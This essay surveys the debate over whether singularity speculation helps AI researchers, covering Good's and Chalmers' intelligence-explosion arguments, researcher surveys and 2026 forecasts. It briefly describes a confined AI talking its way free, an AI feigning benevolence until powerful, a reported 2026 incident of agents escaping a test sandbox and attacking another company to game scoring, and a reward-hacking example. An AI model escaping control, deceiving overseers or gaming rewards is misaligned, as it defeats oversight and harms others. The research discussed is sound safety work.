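# Is speculation about a technological singularity useful to people who build and study AI?

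## What is singularity speculation, and what would make it useful?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical, abrupt transition to machine intelligence far above the human level. People who expect one usually expect it to come through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them because an intelligence explosion could happen without ending in an abrupt transition.

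For most of its history, thinking about either has been long-horizon speculation, meaning reasoning about AI systems that do not yet exist and that the reasoner thinks may be decades away. Since at least 2009, AI researchers have argued over whether such speculation deserves the time of practitioners, the people who build, study or test AI systems for a living. Whether a singularity will happen is a separate question. Even if one were certain, thinking about it now would be useless if nothing anyone does today would alter its course. Thinking about an unlikely singularity could still be useful if it led someone to find a fault in an existing system.

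### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its modern form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine, and he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Much of his paper concerns memory and meaning in the brain. What later readers took from it was a passage of a few sentences, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast as premises and a conclusion. Put together, the reasoning runs as follows:

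1. People will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. They will then improve the method that produced it, and so build a machine more intelligent than any human.
3. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine will be a better designer than any human.
4. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans could design, and so more intelligent than itself.
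5. The same holds for the machine it designs, and for the next.
6. If the gains do not shrink too fast, the series reaches superintelligence. Chalmers sets the mark at a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers qualifies each stage of the argument with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest in continuing, or deliberate prevention.

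Almost everything hangs on the assumption that a more intelligent machine is a proportionately better designer. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and names several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, or might go only loosely with skill at design. Returns might also diminish: in his example a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Such a series never stops, yet it levels off about 21% above its starting point, which nobody would call an explosion. (The philosopher David Thorstad has since attacked the growth assumptions at length.)

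Chalmers restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. He uses one ability that can amplify itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. If better programmers build still better programmers, programming ability grows explosively, and any abilities correlated with it grow too. How many abilities are correlated with it is an open question. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

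### What people have meant by the word

The name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded". His paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), described four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that person and machine count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

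If no present model applies after the singularity, useful thinking has to concern the period leading up to it. Vinge spent much of the paper on that period, discussing whether people could prevent the singularity or confine the machines, and what research computer scientists could begin at once.

Others have used the word differently. Vinge quotes Stanislaw Ulam's recollection that John von Neumann spoke of an "essential singularity" in human history, but remarks that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress. Chalmers mentions a stricter sense, borrowed from mathematics. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of work, and machines as capable as humans do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the machines now work twice as fast, and the ones after that take six months, three months, and so on. All the doublings together take four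 years, by which time speed has passed every finite limit. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but Chalmers thinks machines could advance very far before reaching a physical limit.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016), of the London think tank Sapience Project, concluded that careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a growing rate of change in some quantity, such as computation per dollar. Discontinuity is a turning point past which people cannot foresee events. Superintelligence is a level of ability at which measures such as IQ lose their meaning. Some accounts include only two of the three. On Vinge's reading, von Neumann described acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence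 but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale.

Eden also found that people use "singularity" for two opposite prospects. In one, software surpasses humans and may endanger them. In the other, humans merge with technology and become superintelligent themselves. He blames much of the confusion in the debate on this double meaning.

The discontinuity is the part of the idea that matters most to practitioners. If superintelligence arrives through steady growth, they can learn something about each year's systems from the previous year's, so much of the learning can wait. But if it arrives in a jump, only work finished beforehand will be useful.

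### Four activities under one name

Complaints about "speculation" tend to lump together activities that succeed and fail in quite different ways.

A dated forecast gives a time, and preferably a probability, for a named event. Examples are Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 and Good's judgement, which Vinge quotes, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Good was wrong about the date, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on it.

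A scenario is a story that sets out events in order, though its author need not expect them to happen exactly that way. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Even readers who doubt a detailed scenario can measure real events against it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared *AI 2027* with an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research, and estimated that reality was five months ahead of the scenario.

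A thought experiment isolates one assumption and works out what follows from it. Vinge uses one to argue that locking up a fast-thinking machine will not work. He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argues, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. The passage of time cannot refute this argument, but a critic can challenge its set-up, for instance by asking why the masters would act on the advice.

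A threat model, a term from computer security, describes how a system could do harm, precisely enough that someone can look for the failure. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) supply one in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They suggested that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because being destroyed would keep it from achieving its goals. Without taking a view on what will happen in 2045, a tester can check whether a system behaves differently when it has signs that someone is testing it.

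### What a practitioner could gain, and at what price

Speculation about a singularity could help researchers choose better problems. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped that rigorous models of AI risk would direct scientists, graduate students and funding agencies to the most beneficial areas. Vinge had drawn up a research agenda based on the idea that humans and computers might reach superhuman intelligence together. He proposed mixed human-computer teams at chess tournaments, interfaces that would free users from sitting at a machine, and software to make groups of people more effective than their members. These were all ordinary computer science projects, and the speculation affected only which of them looked important.

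Another use is early preparation, which helps when the work takes longer than the warning period. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer, but concluded that people should start with work whose benefits compound, such as founding research programmes and improving forecasting methods.

The remaining gain is prediction, which is useful to a practitioner only if it changes what she does. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gave an example in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026. He said there is no point in starting a European alternative to the American projects if very powerful AI is two years away, but that it might be the most important thing to do if such AI is ten years away.

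These benefits require different things from the speculation. Someone choosing which problems to work on can do without a date if she has a good threat model. Someone preparing early needs to know roughly how long the preparation will take and how much notice there will be. Only someone making predictions needs to get the timing right.

Any gain from speculation has to be weighed against its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same time, money or attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has one free year. She could build a better test for a fault in present systems, and she is confident that the test would prevent ten harmful failures. Or she could study a fault that only far more capable systems would have. This would prevent 400 failures if the fault appears in the form she imagines and her work still applies by then. The opportunity cost of the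 second project is the ten failures she would not prevent. The second project is the better choice only if the chance that both conditions hold exceeds 10 in 400, or 2.5%. At a 5% chance it would prevent twenty failures on average, and at 1% only four.

Two researchers who want the same things can therefore disagree sharply, because nobody can measure whether such a chance is 1% or 5%. The calculation also ignores the possibility that she, or somebody else, could do the distant work equally well in ten years, in which case doing it now gains only the benefits of being early. An argument against spending the year on a distant problem also doesn't necessarily apply to spending a week thinking about which project to choose, since a week is much less to give up.

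### How distant the event looked in late 2026

In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. By late 2026, informed estimates of its arrival ranged from 2027 to the late 2030s and beyond.

The AI Futures forecasts are among the earliest, and they changed quickly during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the group's timelines as only slightly shorter. Then, on 10 November, all the contributors forecast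 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish contributor, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The November revision relies heavily on one estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that historical rate. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

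Other observers reacted less strongly, or in the opposite direction. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. Later that month, the business outlet Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as a person, before 2028 from 50% to 65%. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected that forecasts of this kind extrapolate from tidy benchmark tasks. He argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling much shorter tasks, and that at OpenAI the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October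 than the forecasts imply. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts of the previous eighteen months had been too slow.

Ord, speaking to Wiblin four months before METR's estimate, expected a longer wait. He said self-improvement probably will not cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he could not rule out nine months. The term usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, but Ord uses it for systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of science.

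The 2027 and 2038 forecasts differ partly because they are for different events. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who could get any entry-level job but could not yet run a large company. He puts the lag between high intelligence and senior-level competence at six months to twenty years, depending on the job. AI could therefore outclass human AI researchers in 2027 but not double the pace of science until 2038. Large disagreements remain even after allowing for this, and the most direct way to narrow them is to measure the feedback itself.

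Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attempted that in September. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computer chips. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In their models it need not, because ideas may become harder to find and some input may run short. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

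- *The return to research*, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
- *The effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities.* On the scale they use, the Epoch Capabilities Index, this comes to about 6.5.
- *The effect of better AI on research effort.* This is the unknown. For the product to exceed 1 it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each one-point gain on the index.

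Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the last figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, and progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips. The researchers call this a rough calculation, think the 9% is rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

METR's later estimate does not contradict them. Better tools can double the pace of a laboratory's work without bringing it to the threshold, which concerns how much each further gain in AI adds to the next. Crossing the threshold would not transform the economy straight away if the gains stayed within tasks such as optimising code, where a machine can easily check its own results. The companies hold most of the figures that would settle the matter sooner. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no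 public data on how much AI laboratories spend on running AI systems for their own research.

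## How have AI researchers judged it since 2009?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in the United States, gave an early verdict from inside the profession. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, who later compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Oren Etzioni, who later polled his colleagues about superintelligence. The panel's task, under terms of reference that cited Good and Vinge, was to separate myth from reality in people's anxieties about AI.

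### The Asilomar panel

The panel's members conferred by email and phone for several months, and most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, hoped to match the clarity of the biologists' report but saw no other resemblance between the meetings. The biologists had met during a moratorium on experiments that had only recently become possible, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

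The panel divided into three subgroups:

- *Pace, concerns and control* examined what the public, science-fiction writers and futurists expected of AI, including an intelligence explosion.
- *Shorter-term challenges* considered privacy, cooperation between people and machines, systems that can explain their reasoning, and criminal or hostile uses of AI.
- *Ethical and legal issues* took up liability for unforeseen behaviour and people's reactions to machines that seem to have feelings.

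AAAI had planned a subgroup on the nature and timing of potentially disruptive advances. The chairs' report instead includes a subgroup on shorter-term challenges and contains no estimate of when a disruptive advance might come.

Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" among the panel's members about the singularity, an intelligence explosion, and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The members nevertheless agreed on the value of research into understanding and verifying the range of things a complex computer system might do. Some also wanted better definitions of "intelligence explosion" and its different forms, because technical work on these would probably show how likely such events were. Cunningham and colleagues did work of this kind seventeen years later, when they tried to calculate the threshold for self-sustaining progress.

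The subgroup on pace and control suggested telling outsiders that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and returning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

The panel now looks far-sighted about one of those challenges, malicious software that could learn and reason. It knew of no real case but recommended work on defences before any appeared. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI got out of an isolated test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to outwit it. Because no criminal had sent the agents, the attack was also a loss of control, though not on the scale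 the panel had doubted. Research on verifying behaviour was at least as relevant to it as research on crime. Actionable and radical concerns have turned out to be harder to separate than the panel's advice implied.

The plan to share the rationale was mostly not carried out. Horvitz and Selman called their report interim and said the final one had yet to appear. As of 2026, AAAI's page on the panel still offers only a report from the chairs, slides from a 2009 briefing and a newspaper article. The interim report records that the members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but gives almost no argument for that view and no count of how many held it. At least one member partly dissented. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on pace and control, later told a correspondent that many people had supported its wording, but that he would not dismiss an AI chain reaction within a few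 decades and was trying his hardest to bring one about.

### Why opinion began to change

About five years after the panel, Selman described how researchers' views had changed, in slides for a talk called *Intelligence Explosion*. In 2009, he recalled, the general feeling was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings came from outside the field, and researchers found them alarmist. By the time of the talk, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

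Selman gave most of the credit to machine perception. For fifty years researchers had developed methods of planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the surroundings. Nothing did so reliably, and he said that even the self-driving car Stanley drove "blind" in 2005. Once neural networks began to recognise images and speech, the older methods could use their output. The networks' core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed far more data and computing power. Selman noted that nobody had anticipated the advance, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks by then.

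On this account, researchers changed their minds because of an engineering result rather than the arguments about an intelligence explosion. Good's reasoning was the same in 2014 as in 2009, but the event looked closer, so preparing for it seemed less like a waste of time. Selman still saw no consensus on what to do, and he expected restrictions on underlying technologies such as face recognition to be hard to achieve. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate AI modules that monitor a running system. The first of these is close to what the 2009 panel had recommended while it was still sceptical.

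### Why most practitioners stayed out of the debate

Many researchers had not changed their minds by 2016. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke at AAAI's conference in Phoenix about his book *Superintelligence*, which is about how to make sure that AI far beyond human ability turns out well. Some attendees complained on social media that the invitation gave him undeserved credibility. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, assumed in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that most of the others had shrugged and gone back to work, and he offered several explanations.

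Researchers were wary of such speculation partly because of the field's history. Early researchers had promised too much, and funders cut their budgets in what became known as AI winters. Those who stayed in the field learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, and many who worked on machine learning stopped calling their subject AI. Researchers also had little career incentive to speculate, because they won their peers' respect with better algorithms for established problems, and very little philosophy appeared at the major conferences.

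Conitzer also gave technical reasons. Researchers thought that several components of a superintelligent system were still missing. They had seen programs beat chess champions with special-purpose methods that were of little use elsewhere, and had learned to take each such success as a sign that the hard problems lay somewhere else. They also found prediction difficult over periods much shorter than those Bostrom considered. Conitzer observed that more time remained until the end of the century than had passed since Alan Turing's 1936 paper laid the foundations of computer science.

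The missing components and the difficulty of prediction are reasons to doubt the speculation. But fear of hype and career incentives would have kept researchers quiet whether or not Bostrom was right, so their silence before 2016 was weaker evidence against the singularity than it may have seemed. Conitzer himself pointed out that most researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind the recent successes, until a few persistent colleagues made it succeed.

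At the conference, Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew supportive laughter when he remarked that Bostrom's talk contained no data, though he acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president and a member of the 2009 panel, doubted that the kind of intelligence explosion Bostrom described would happen, and asked what experiments could test the idea. His question was more useful to practitioners than Etzioni's remark because they could act on it. Conitzer concluded that AI researchers did not yet know how to engage usefully with superintelligence, but that those who knew the most about AI should not be complacent.

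Teachers made a similar judgment the following year. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) called the singularity "likely to be a low-probability problem" compared with unemployment and autonomous weapons, but said the stakes were extremely high. They did not estimate the probability, so a reader could not tell whether the high stakes outweighed the low probability.

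Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz helped to found, published its first report in 2016. Its panel found no reason to regard AI as an imminent threat to humankind. This judgement concerned the near future and did not refute Bostrom's longer-term argument. The third report came out in 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among its conclusions that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging, and that few people had predicted even five years earlier where AI would be. The same list also prominently features cybersecurity, military AI and faked images, so the later panel had not simply accepted the idea of a singularity.

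### A poll and a quarrel about what it meant

In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for significant and sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts, in *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied. Of these, 67.5% thought it was more than 25 years away, 25% thought it would never come, and 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years. None expected it within 10 years.

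Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review*, under a subtitle saying that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that the poll had no question about threats. Etzioni had inferred that the fellows were unconcerned by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore climate change.

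Dafoe and Russell also pointed to an earlier survey in which Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level machine intelligence. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effect would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell compared the two surveys in detail and found the results similar, according to a note from FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. Dafoe was a research associate there and so hardly neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting him, because a researcher can expect superintelligence in forty years and still think it dangerous.

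Etzioni replied in November 2016 that he and his critics agreed on the need for data. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The poll's forecasts have held up so far. None of the fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and by March 2026 no system met Bostrom's definition. But even if the forecasts prove correct, they can't show whether preparation should begin within those ten years.

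### What researchers say about priorities

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has put that question more directly to people who publish at leading AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define AI safety research as AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. They asked some participants how much society should prioritise it "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", with five answers from "much less" to "much more". The participant totals come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

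| Survey | Took part | Answered this question | Wanted "more" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,329 | 70% |

Most of the rise came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The rise does not show that researchers favor long-horizon speculation, because the definition covers testing a hiring program for bias as well as studying superintelligence. The phrase "relative to how much it is currently prioritized" also refers to a different amount of effort each time, so someone whose ideal level never changed might answer differently in 2016 and 2023.

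Another set of questions, closer to the speculation, covered Russell's worry that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", as Grace and colleagues summarised it. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on *today* than other problems. This is the closest the surveys come to a judgement about whether the distant problem should displace other work now.

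Respondents were also divided on the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. When Grace and colleagues described this argument, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers could evidently take the risk seriously themselves and still think that outsiders worried about it for bad reasons.

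The latest survey in the series took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 after it removed people invited by mistake. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years sooner than in the 2023 survey. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%.

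Other surveys have found less alarm. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish on computational linguistics. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 64% disagreed. The 327 respondents came from a population of 6,323. They were judging only whether such a catastrophe was plausible, so a researcher who put its probability at 1% could have answered either way.

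### What such surveys cannot show

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, which matters only if the people who replied differ from those who didn't. If, for illustration, only 40% of those who did not reply wanted more priority for safety research, the share across everyone contacted would be about 45%, instead of the 70% found among those who replied. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject in advance. They looked for signs of bias and found none that would change the results much.

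Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, and 10.3% about its social effects. This is evidence against campaigners having filled in the forms, but it also means that most answers came from people who had not studied the question closely. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, perhaps because thinking about the risk makes people worry, or because worried people think about it more.

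Wording had a large effect on dates. Some 2023 respondents gave the year by which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability in particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. Wording had less effect on answers about extinction. AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* that the median was 5% for three of four differently worded questions and 10% for the other. Respondents evidently had a fairly stable view of the danger, though it may not be accurate.

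These surveys also miss some researchers at the leading AI companies, a group that has become more important. The surveys draw their lists from published papers, and those companies publish less than they used to. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably contains too few of these researchers.

### Who counts as an insider

In 2009 the AAAI panel contrasted scientists with lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. In 2016 Conitzer described both Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, as outsiders to the AI community. Etzioni relied on the same contrast when he appealed to "the people who should really know".

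It was never quite accurate to say that only outsiders made strong claims about a near-term singularity or extreme risks from superintelligent AI. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex, lists people working in AI who had made such claims, starting with Russell. The list cannot show how common these opinions are, because it includes only people who held them.

In 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such talk drew attention away from present harms. Tegmark, Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio were on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Conitzer and Dietterich were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as was Arvind Narayanan, a prominent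 critic of AI hype. Advising on the report does not imply belief in the singularity, but the range of advisers shows that people who disagree about it now work on the same assessments of risk.

The most alarming statements of 2026 came from inside the companies. In July, AI company staff issued a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful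 risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The same month, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, whose careers began in universities, published a joint paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others.

Company researchers may be better informed because they see systems before anyone else does. Todd found that forecasts were generally too slow, except those of company leaders, which were only a little too optimistic. But accurately forecasting eighteen months of progress is different from judging the chance of extinction, on which nobody has a track record. Employees also have a stake in their company's importance. In a video interview published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. SMARTmania notes that Palisade concedes its twelve interviewees are not representative,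 because it approached people through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented.

Asking more kinds of people creates other difficulties. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which gathers expert judgements over successive rounds. Its contributors include people at a bank, an insurance company and a university animal welfare programme. NDTV reports in *Will AI End Humanity?* that the study's more than 270 experts estimated a 10% chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. A cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without a singularity, so this estimate is not comparable with Hubinger's.

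### Where the dissent lies now

Researchers are still sceptical, but much of their scepticism now concerns how AI will advance, and how fast. In 2025, a second AAAI presidential panel, on the future of AI research, reported that about three quarters of the 475 people who answered its survey thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could agree with them and still expect a breakthrough soon by another route.

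Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, even though no system could yet improve itself recursively. Most expected AI to progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Interviews with 25 people cannot establish how wide this gap is across the profession, or whether company researchers know more or simply work among colleagues who expect explosive growth.

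A poll by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026 found similar divisions among 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 26% thought AI could already speed up its own development with little human help, 21% expected this within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. Just over half believed AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Only 8% found it not at all plausible that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

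The sample is small, and the respondents did not agree about when an explosion might come. But among those who chose to reply, outright dismissal was much less common than in 2009. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in what is apparently the same poll wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Most of the Cybernews respondents, however, saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society.

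## Has speculation pointed researchers to the right problems?

Surveys can measure how worried researchers are, but worried researchers may still be working on the wrong problems. The best argument for speculating about a singularity is that it helps them choose better ones. A fault in an AI system may stay hidden while the system is weak, either because the system isn't good enough at its task to exploit the fault or because it never meets the conditions that trigger it. Someone who asks what would go wrong with a far more capable version may find the fault before it does harm.

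In a talk called *Aligning Massive Models*, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt describes an AI system whose designers want traffic to flow, so they reward it for raising the average speed of the cars. The system scores highest by keeping one car stopped on the slip road while the rest drive fast on the motorway. To use invented numbers, if nineteen cars drive at 100 km/h and the twentieth stands still, the average is 95 km/h, which beats the average of 90 when all twenty drive at 90. Rewarding a short average journey time would have prevented this, because the stopped car never arrives. The two rewards look interchangeable, and Steinhardt argues that the difference starts to matter only with scale. Tests on a weaker system that never found this strategy would not reveal the difference. But a designer could have found the problem with pencil and paper by asking at the start which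 arrangement of cars gives the highest score.

In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* (2022), Steinhardt compares AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago by stacking uranium. The pile would do nothing at 56 layers, but at 57, left alone, it would consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. Fermi could work safely because he understood the physics, measured the pile continuously and had cadmium rods to damp the reaction. Steinhardt concedes that AI researchers have no equivalent theory or measurements. He hopes to get them by combining thought experiments with carefully chosen real experiments, so even he treats speculation as only half of the method.

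### Which distant problems are open to work now

Seven years earlier, Steinhardt (2015), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, had offered a way to choose among distant problems. Then a doctoral student in machine learning, he was writing for other researchers and addressed their common objection that it is too early to worry and that the discussion will be better informed once AI has advanced. He called this "quite reasonable in the abstract", but thought it failed for at least some risks, because researchers already understood reasonably well how they would arise, some of the trouble would come in the medium term, and research could begin to reduce it. In many cases the same research would also make existing systems more usable.

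That last advantage should matter most to a sceptic. In the earlier example of a researcher with one free year, the project on a distant fault prevented nothing if that fault never appeared. Work that also improves today's systems has some value even then.

Steinhardt separated ordinary engineering problems from extraordinary ones. His example of an ordinary problem was a program for recognising names in text that was 92% accurate on one collection and 58% on another that looked much the same. Fixing this kind of fragility requires no opinion about superintelligence. Extraordinary problems were failures that could harm a large fraction of the world's population, and he thought each of them unlikely but not implausible.

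His most specific argument for extra precautions was that a machine that learns the wrong values may never run into anything that shows they are wrong. Learning a false fact, by contrast, leads to wrong predictions, which give the machine a chance to correct the mistake. He concluded that researchers should develop algorithms that learn values, so that programmers need not write them in by hand, and should study how to learn from unreliable evidence, since people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they value on reflection. He also proposed work on formal proofs of good behaviour, on making a system's reasoning transparent, and on mapping particular risks. He included thought experiments under the mapping of risks but expected them to play a modest role, informing intuition and pointing to specific technical problems.

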